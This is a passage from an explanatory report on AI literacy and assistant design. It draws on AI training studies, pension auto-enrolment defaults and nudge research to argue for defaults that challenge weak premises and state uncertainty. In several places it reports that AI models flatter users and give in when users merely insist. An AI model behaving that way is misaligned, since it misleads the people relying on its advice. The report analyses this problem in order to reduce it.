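The strongest-sounding evidence for AI training comes from a survey of 1,906 adults by Savoldi and colleagues, which found that training was the main predictor of what they call purposeful use. Among the 1,533 people who used chatbots, those with training used them more often to learn, create content and find ideas, but not significantly more often to look up information or for leisure. These differences in frequency remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education, income and experience with similar tools. On average, 62% of the activities trained users did with chatbots were for work or study, compared with 50% for untrained users.

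The survey cannot show that training caused any of this. Savoldi and colleagues questioned each person only once, so some may have started using AI for work before they looked for a course. Employers may also train the people whose jobs involve AI. The researchers counted people who had taught themselves from online tutorials as trained, and those people probably already enjoyed learning and had a use for AI in mind. Curiosity could explain both their training and their purposeful use.

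The participants had also volunteered after seeing the survey in newspapers or on social media or hearing of it from friends, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that this makes their findings conservative, because divides that appear even among educated people are probably larger among everyone else. That is reasonable for the size of the divides, but it doesn't show what caused them. The international study of adult skills found that most of a similar link between training and digital ability was explained by who chose to train.

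It is also unclear whether purposeful use is better for people's knowledge. The researchers call their classification exploratory. They count looking up a fact as passive and writing an email with AI as active, but a person may well learn more from looking up the fact.

### What governments and schools ask for

Official programmes have grown faster than the evidence for them. In February 2026, the US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework to guide training providers. It covers how AI works, how to use it responsibly, how to direct it and how to evaluate its answers. According to Axios, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, helped raise $500 million in June for a retraining initiative called RAISE US.

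The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty from February 2025. Article 4 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a rule under which the Commission and member states would encourage organisations to train their staff. Neither version requires staff to learn to configure AI, and neither covers people who use it only at home, such as those who are retired or out of work.

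Schools reach people from every background. In 2025, the OECD and the European Commission drafted a framework for schools that comes closer to teaching configuration. Its four areas are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Managing AI includes deciding whether to use it for a task and giving it specific instructions.

Xiao and colleagues observe that most AI literacy teaching shows students how to prompt for better output rather than how to prompt so that they learn. A pupil could master this without ever asking an assistant to question an argument. Adult classes tend to concentrate on basics and safety. For example, OATS, an American organisation that teaches technology to older people, has developed ten classes that introduce AI and popular assistants, show people how to spot deceptive AI content and explore safe everyday uses.

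AI education in schools depends on teachers. Estonia's AI Leap planned to train 3,000 of them. According to the World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through a national online network, and Romania has trained nearly 83,000, almost half its active teachers. The World Bank describes teacher training in AI as uneven and often theoretical. It also notes that national exams in these countries rarely test critical thinking, so schools have little reason to spend time on it. It recommends randomized trials, or something equally rigorous, before countries introduce such programmes nationwide, and the Peruvian teachers' course supports that recommendation.

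### Writing the terms: an exercise

Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* includes a ten-minute exercise called "Set the terms". Each person writes a short text to put at the start of important AI conversations. In it, they state how the assistant should interact with them, what kind of disagreement they want and what the assistant should point out. The group then compares results. Nobody appears to have tested the exercise, but a teacher could extend it using what the trials found.

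In a class for adults looking for work, the teacher might hand out a plan by a man who wants to deliver parcels. He expects to deliver 100 a day at $1.50 each, 250 days a year, which would bring in $37,500. His van, fuel and insurance will cost $16,500, which leaves him $21,000.

Most first attempts at setting terms will probably resemble "be honest and helpful". An assistant already tries to be both, so this changes little. The teacher asks what the man would regret not having heard. Someone points out that he has no idea whether there will be 100 parcels a day. With 70, he would be left with only $9,750. The class now has something definite to ask for, and a better version might read:

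"When I show you a plan, name the assumption that matters most and say how I could check it. Tell me when you are guessing. If I disagree without giving a reason, keep your view. If I give you evidence, reconsider. If the plan is sound, say so."

Next the learners test the terms, a step Anthropic's exercise leaves out. They paste the plan into one chat with the terms and another without them. If both answers question the 100 parcels, the assistant did not need the instruction. Then they insist, without giving a reason, that there will be 100, because models mostly gave in to users under this sort of pressure. Finally they add that the depot has guaranteed 100 parcels a day in writing. Good terms should make the assistant keep its objection when the learners merely insist and drop it when they mention the guarantee. If it still objects to the number after that, the terms are making it disagree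 even when it has good reason not to.

Comparing results should help people who can write a clear sentence but do not know what to want from an assistant, as seemed true of many participants in the study of ChatGPT and Gemini users. They can copy a classmate's instructions. Learners can then save the text in their custom instructions, since it is under 250 characters, about a sixth of what ChatGPT's free plan allows. A saved guardrail also keeps working after the learner has forgotten how to write one, which addresses the forgetting that Xiao and colleagues measured.

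### Which skills last

One objection to this teaching is that it goes out of date. A course that taught people in early 2025 to select a reasoning model by hand would have been wrong by August, when ChatGPT began selecting one automatically, and partly right again in December. Advice about what AI cannot do also goes out of date. Ayre and colleagues based their lesson on ChatGPT as it was between late 2023 and May 2024, but by the time they published their results, ChatGPT could draw on real sources when answering. They expect the skills people need for health questions to keep changing. Someone who learned in 2024 never to ask a chatbot about symptoms may keep avoiding it long after it has become good at answering.

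The children in Peru became skilled with one laptop but not with the internet, so narrow skills may not transfer. The results of the AI trials are somewhat more encouraging. The French pupils applied what they had learned to science problems the workshop had not covered, and the Toronto students applied their training to an unfamiliar topic. But the Toronto students wrote their prompts for that topic on paper, so the test did not measure how well they would work with a chatbot. Neither study tested whether these habits carry over to a different model, and no randomized trial discussed here followed AI learners for more than six weeks.

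Skills that do not depend on a particular product should last longest. Leaving a source to see what others say about it is a way to check websites that works equally well on a chatbot's answer. People can test any assistant that accepts instructions by asking the same question with and without an instruction, or by adding a piece of evidence to see whether the answer changes. Menus and model names are better covered in a short help page that somebody keeps up to date.

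Knowledge of the subject probably lasts longest, but it is also the hardest thing to teach in an afternoon. A lesson can give everyone the same material, but people with experience of the subject will still get more out of it.

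## Design that asks less of the user

A default reaches everybody who does nothing, including people whom a course fails to help because they never enrol or forget what it taught. The clearest evidence that a default can narrow gaps between groups comes from American workplace pensions.

### Automatic enrolment in pension plans

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, an account in which employees save part of their pay for retirement. Traditionally, employees joined by filling in a form or making a phone call, and had to choose how much to save and how to invest it. This required something like customization literacy, because an employee had to know that the plan existed, decide what to ask for and then ask.

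*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that reversed this arrangement on 1 April 1998. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Employees could change the rate or the investment at any time. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months.

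| Share saving in the plan | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| All new employees | 37% | 86% |
| White employees | 43% | 88% |
| Black employees | 22% | 81% |
| Pay group with the lowest participation | 13% | 80% |
| Pay group with the highest participation | 68% | 95% |

The participation gap between white and Black employees fell from 21 percentage points to 7, and the gap between pay groups fell from 55 to 15. Men and women ended up participating at almost the same rate. Black employees were 1.6 times as likely as white employees to be outside the plan, up from 1.4 times, but far fewer people in either group were outside it.

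The company also let new employees join immediately instead of after a year, but this seems to have made little difference. Among people who still had to sign up, 49.4% of those who could join earlier were saving after 15 to 27 months, compared with 48.7% of those who had waited.

Automatic enrolment did not require anyone to learn about pensions. Madrian and Shea cite studies in which financial education from employers was associated with participation rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher. They expected automatic enrolment to raise company-wide participation by about 25 points.

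The default also led some people to save less. Average saving among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, mostly because people who would have saved nothing now saved 3%. But about 12% of new employees saved 3% when they would probably have joined anyway at a different rate, and most people who chose their own rate picked 6% or more. Counting everyone, including those who saved nothing, average saving rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Madrian and Shea attribute the default's effect to inertia and to employees taking it as advice from the company.

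Later research found that much of the gain in saving disappears over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 people hired by nine companies in the year after automatic policies were introduced with 55,937 hired in the year before. The companies introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the saving rate, or both. Estimates based on people's first year at work and on optimistic assumptions about who would accept the increases suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The full estimate was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone also added 0.6%, and yearly increases alone added 0.2%.

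Several things eroded the gain. Employees who had to sign themselves up gradually caught up. At companies with automatic increases, only 40% of those still employed accepted the first increase. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in cash.

An AI default could lose some of its effect in similar ways. People who start without it may learn to ask for criticism, and people who have it may turn it off. It also works only while they use that company's assistant, much as a pension default lapses when someone changes jobs. A large effect in the first month would therefore be weak evidence of the effect after several years. The average effect on saving also doesn't show whether the gap between poorer and richer employees stayed smaller, which matters more here.

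### How strong defaults are, and for whom

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies. An average like this is too high if researchers tend to publish their successes and not their failures.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this bias in a larger collection of nudge studies. A nudge, such as a default, changes how people encounter a choice without removing any options. The correction reduced the average effect of all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. That range is too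 wide to show whether such nudges work on average.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the correction, pointing out that 91% of the published estimates were positive. The statistical models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so they imply that many nudges backfired and went unreported. But the same data could arise if most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Even in the corrected models, the nudges that worked in the intended direction had an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

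The research blog Data Colada considers the average meaningless before and after correction, because the studies have too little in common. In one experiment, for example, cafeteria customers got larger portions. The effect was counted as 3.08 standard deviations, mainly because so many people cleared their plates that there was little variation to divide by. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

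This dispute barely affects the pension result, which comes from one company's records of what its employees did. But it means nobody can use an average from this literature to predict the effect of a new default in an AI assistant.

The effect of defaults on the gap between groups depends largely on whom they influence. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, ran six studies on choices such as credit cards, retirement saving and health decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Defaults and other nudges had more influence on people with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and weaker number skills. Nudges towards better options therefore narrowed the differences between people's choices, while nudges towards worse options widened them. Mrkva and colleagues explain that people who know less about a subject feel less certain and more anxious,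 and form their preferences on the spot, so they rely more on cues in how the choice is presented. However, they also cite an earlier investigation in which education made no difference to the effect of defaults.

The worked estimate shows how this could apply to AI even if everyone responded to a default equally. In the starting case, 40% of more educated users and 20% of less educated users configure their assistants, which adds 0.5 to each one's benefit. If a default gave everyone that same 0.5, it would help the 60% of more educated users and 80% of less educated users who hadn't configured theirs. The average benefit would rise by 0.30 in the more educated group and 0.40 in the less educated group. But if a flattering default did equal harm, and only people who configured their assistants escaped it, the averages would fall by the same amounts.

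Security software is a simpler case, because hardly anyone wants the worse option. In 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message. Everyone with the current version of the app had this protection, whether or not they knew what encryption was. A gap could remain in who compares security codes to confirm a contact's identity, because that step is optional and users have to know about it and make the effort.

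### Designs for AI assistants

Each of the designs below takes over a different part of customization literacy and leaves the user with something to do.

| Design | What the user no longer has to do | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default that states uncertainty and challenges weak premises | Know that criticism is available and ask for it | Judge whether the objection is right |
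| Clarifying questions | Know which facts matter | Answer them |
| Presets | Put the request into words | Find the menu and choose well |
| Tutoring mode | Write rules for good teaching | Turn it on and leave it on |
| Settings offered at first use | Discover that there is a choice | Know what they want |
| Visible, editable memory | Guess what the system has stored | Understand how it affects answers |
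| Instructions written by others | Know what to ask for and how to word it | Decide whose instructions to trust |

**Challenging weak premises.** A company can train a model to challenge weak premises, or write the instruction once into the system prompt, so that every user gets this behaviour by default. The tests by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that this is feasible without making the replies colder. Users may still turn it off. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and judgement, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. Most employees want money in retirement, but someone who asks for a business plan may not want to hear doubts about it. Users would be less likely to turn off a default that raised only the objection most likely to change their decision, such as doubt about the café's 200 customers a day, than one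 that criticised everything.

**Stating uncertainty.** An assistant could mark the parts of an answer it is least sure of, so that users know what to check. Suppose five answers in 100 are wrong, and the assistant marks ten as uncertain, including four of the wrong ones. A user who checks those ten will find four errors, while a user who checks ten at random will find an average of 0.5.

After interviewing eight users, Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, designed a mock-up of ChatGPT that underlined doubtful passages in yellow. One user had said that an answer on an unfamiliar subject looked comprehensive but that they could not tell whether it was accurate. Six of the eight tried the mock-up by going through the steps of writing an email about a meeting. They liked the underlining, and one said it increased their trust. But the mock-up was a set of designed screens,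 not a working assistant, so the underlining could not have shown that an answer deserved more trust. People may welcome marks of uncertainty whether or not the marks are accurate, so companies should measure how many errors the marks catch as well as how users feel about them.

An assistant can be designed to ask for missing facts before it answers. This would help people who leave out necessary information, as many did in the British medical trial. Asking is also a gentle way to challenge a premise. The assistant could ask the café owner, "Where does the figure of 200 customers come from?" without saying the figure is wrong, and a good answer would settle whether it is.

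Thu and Kocaballi's mock-up also asked questions of this kind. Some participants said it reduced their work, but one worried about being asked too many questions. Participants also found it strange for an AI to question them. The study had only six participants and didn't measure results, so it can identify problems but can't show that the questions improved anyone's decision. A sensible rule would be to ask only when different answers would lead to different advice.

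**Tutoring modes.** In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints. Students who select it don't need to know how to write the kind of prompt that the Toronto course taught. But unlike the students with the mathematics tutor in Turkey, they can switch it off at any point, so they still have to be willing to keep it on. A school that provides its own tutor can enforce this way of working during lessons, but not on a pupil's phone at home.

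An assistant could ask new users whether they want it to point out weak assumptions. This would tell them that they have a choice, but they would not yet have seen what the settings do. In the study of ChatGPT and Gemini users, many people changed their minds about memory once they had seen personalized answers to their own questions. It would probably be better to wait until a user asks for advice on something important, show a supportive answer and a critical one side by side, and ask which kind they want in future.

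**Visible and editable memory.** The same result suggests that users need to see how each stored fact affects an answer, as well as a list of the facts. Thu and Kocaballi tested a similar display, which linked each part of a user's request to the part of the answer it had influenced. Most participants named it among their favourite features, and one called it a "game changer". If an assistant did the same for memory, and the links were accurate, the café owner could see that a sentence praising her plan came from a note that she likes encouragement, without having to repeat her question in an unpersonalized chat. She could then delete the note.

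People who don't know what to ask for can borrow instructions from someone who does. *Knoll* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) presents a browser extension that lets people write and share "modules" of knowledge, which it adds to the questions they ask ChatGPT or Claude. A new doctoral student, for example, could import a module in which older students describe what different supervisors are like. In two months, 203 people downloaded the extension. They imported 30 different modules but created only nine, so borrowing seems to have been more popular than writing. When a question needed outside knowledge, human judges preferred the answer with a module 81.5% of the time.

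The modules sometimes got in the way. One user asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an essay, and because the extension had added the assignment's guidelines, ChatGPT changed the content as well. Shared instructions to be critical could similarly produce objections when the user only wants a spelling check. Zhao and colleagues tested modules that supply information, not ones that change how an assistant behaves. The idea should carry over to behaviour, since a librarian, a union or a debt adviser could publish a short instruction for people to copy, though somebody would still have to tell people that it exists.

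Another system, Promptile, finds recurring instructions in a person's past chats and offers them for new tasks (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that they had developed instructions they used repeatedly, such as "When your opinion differs from mine, you need to persuade me." In tests on records of real conversations, Promptile brought answers closer to what users wanted.

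This would save effort for people who already configure their assistants well, but it can't recover a request for criticism from the chats of someone who has never made one. On its own, it would probably widen the gap between them. It also keeps the instructions that produced results the user liked, so it could preserve a request for flattery as easily as one for honesty. A version that offered one person's successful instructions to others, with permission, would help beginners more.

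### Simple presets and fine control

OpenAI made its case for presets when it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Simo, the executive in charge of the company's applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. According to OpenAI's research, many users prefer simple, guided control to many settings or a blank field. Expert users want finer control, so the company also improved custom instructions, which ChatGPT had not always followed. It might keep using em dashes after a user told it to stop, or drift away from a personality as a conversation continued.

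Independent evidence supports the claim that few people want full control. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues showed 109 survey participants examples of system prompts and asked how much they wanted to see and change. The table gives the share who preferred each kind of influence.

| Preferred influence over the system prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Set it according to their own preferences, without writing it from scratch | 20% |
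| Choose between presets | 15% |
| Let it adapt automatically | 14% |
| Edit it without restrictions | 8% |
| Know how it is designed, but not change it | 8% |
| No influence | 13% |

In all, 79% of participants wanted some form of control. One did not want to "act as a developer for the AI" because they feared making the answers worse. Another said they would like to see examples because they didn't always know what to type, a problem that borrowed instructions address. Asked when they wanted to exercise control, 47% chose a settings page and 38% chose their first use of the system.

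These participants were not typical users. On average they rated their knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100, 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed. Just 8% wanted to edit a system prompt freely, and the share in the general population is probably smaller. However, the survey recorded what people said they wanted, which can be a poor predictor, as it was for the ChatGPT users who changed their minds about memory.

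A menu of presets helps people think better only if it includes a preset that does so. In ChatGPT, a user who wants more disagreement has to infer that "Candid" comes closest. This kind of guided control leads people towards the choices the company thought of. A preset called "Point out weak assumptions" would be just as easy to select, and users would also learn from its name that they can ask for this.

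### Who should set the default

Relying on defaults gives more power to whoever sets them, which at present is mostly the company that sells the assistant. A company profits when people come back, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to an assistant that flattered them. Businesses already use defaults to sell. Mrkva and colleagues cite a study in which preselecting cars with premium features raised the average purchase price by $1,500. Several participants in Neumann and colleagues' survey suspected the same of AI, and one thought that a system prompt "could reflect the company's agenda".

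Simo accepts that what people enjoy now can conflict with what they want in the long run. She says that if she could edit her husband's traits, it would be a bad idea to make him always agree with her, and she compares an assistant that always agrees to such a husband. This shows that OpenAI understands the problem, but not that it will accept lower use to solve it. Its record is mixed, since it quickly withdrew a flattering model but later shortened the default thinking time because people liked faster answers.

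A single default for everyone could also make people's views more alike. If hundreds of millions of people hear the same objection to the same idea, a mistake in that objection will reach more people than a mistake in any newspaper would. One survey participant complained that technologists share the values of "a few urban centers" rather than those of the people who use their products.

How much a default pushes users toward the same views depends on what it does. An assistant that asks where a figure comes from will lead a café owner and a parcel driver to look for different evidence, and neither has to adopt the assistant's opinion. An assistant that supplies its own conclusion pushes everyone toward that conclusion. This distinction is useful for plans and calculations but fails in politics, where people disagree about which premises are weak. On political questions, a default that sets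 out the strongest case for each side is safer than one that chooses which beliefs to challenge. Personalization would produce more variety, but some of it would come from telling people what they already believe.

Defaults also raise a question of autonomy, because someone else decides how an adult's assistant will treat them. One reader replied to Simo's post that pushback from a model can become paternalism when they are trying to get something done, and that they look for consistency in tools and pushback in humans. That preference is reasonable, and people who hold it should be able to have a compliant assistant. But an assistant has to behave in some way before its user has chosen, so a company that doesn't make criticism the default is also deciding for its users.

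The usual reply is that a default leaves people free if they can easily change it. The pension study shows why ease matters. Employees could choose another saving rate whenever they liked, but 65% of those hired under automatic enrolment were still at 3%. Some were content with that rate and others had not got round to changing it, but the figure does not show how many were in each group. For an AI assistant, a button below each objection that says "Fewer of these" would give users a fairer chance to change the default than a setting three menus deep. A company could check whether the default is easy to change by asking users what they want and comparing their answers with their settings. If graduates who dislike the default usually change it and other people who dislike it usually do not, it is easy to change only for people who are already skilled.

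According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge does not change its influence on them. A company could therefore announce that its assistant challenges weak assumptions by default without losing the benefit. For the same reason, a notice in the settings would do little to protect people from an assistant that flatters them by default.

Outside testing offers better protection. Researchers could open ordinary free accounts, submit a plan with a doubtful assumption, and count how often the assistant mentions the assumption. They could then push back with and without evidence, as in the classroom exercise with the parcel driver's plan. They would need to use the consumer app, because a test through the developer interface can miss the company's system prompt and memory. Using accounts with different chat histories would help show whether people who write in simple language get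 fewer objections. The tests would have to be repeated often, since a company can rewrite a system prompt overnight.

Such tests would also ease the conflict users see between transparency and security. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, but 73% accepted that publishing them carries security risks. Testers can report how an assistant behaves without publishing its system prompt. The tests would only measure the assistant's answers, though, and finding out what people learn from those answers would take experiments lasting months.

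Governments have set defaults when they considered the stakes high enough. As Choi and colleagues note, a US law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically and to raise their saving rate over time. A law about AI defaults would be much harder to write, because an inspector can check that a plan enrols people at a given rate but not whether an assistant has challenged the right assumption. A more practical rule would require companies to let outsiders test their defaults and to publish the results for free plans, which affect the most people, separately from those for paid plans.
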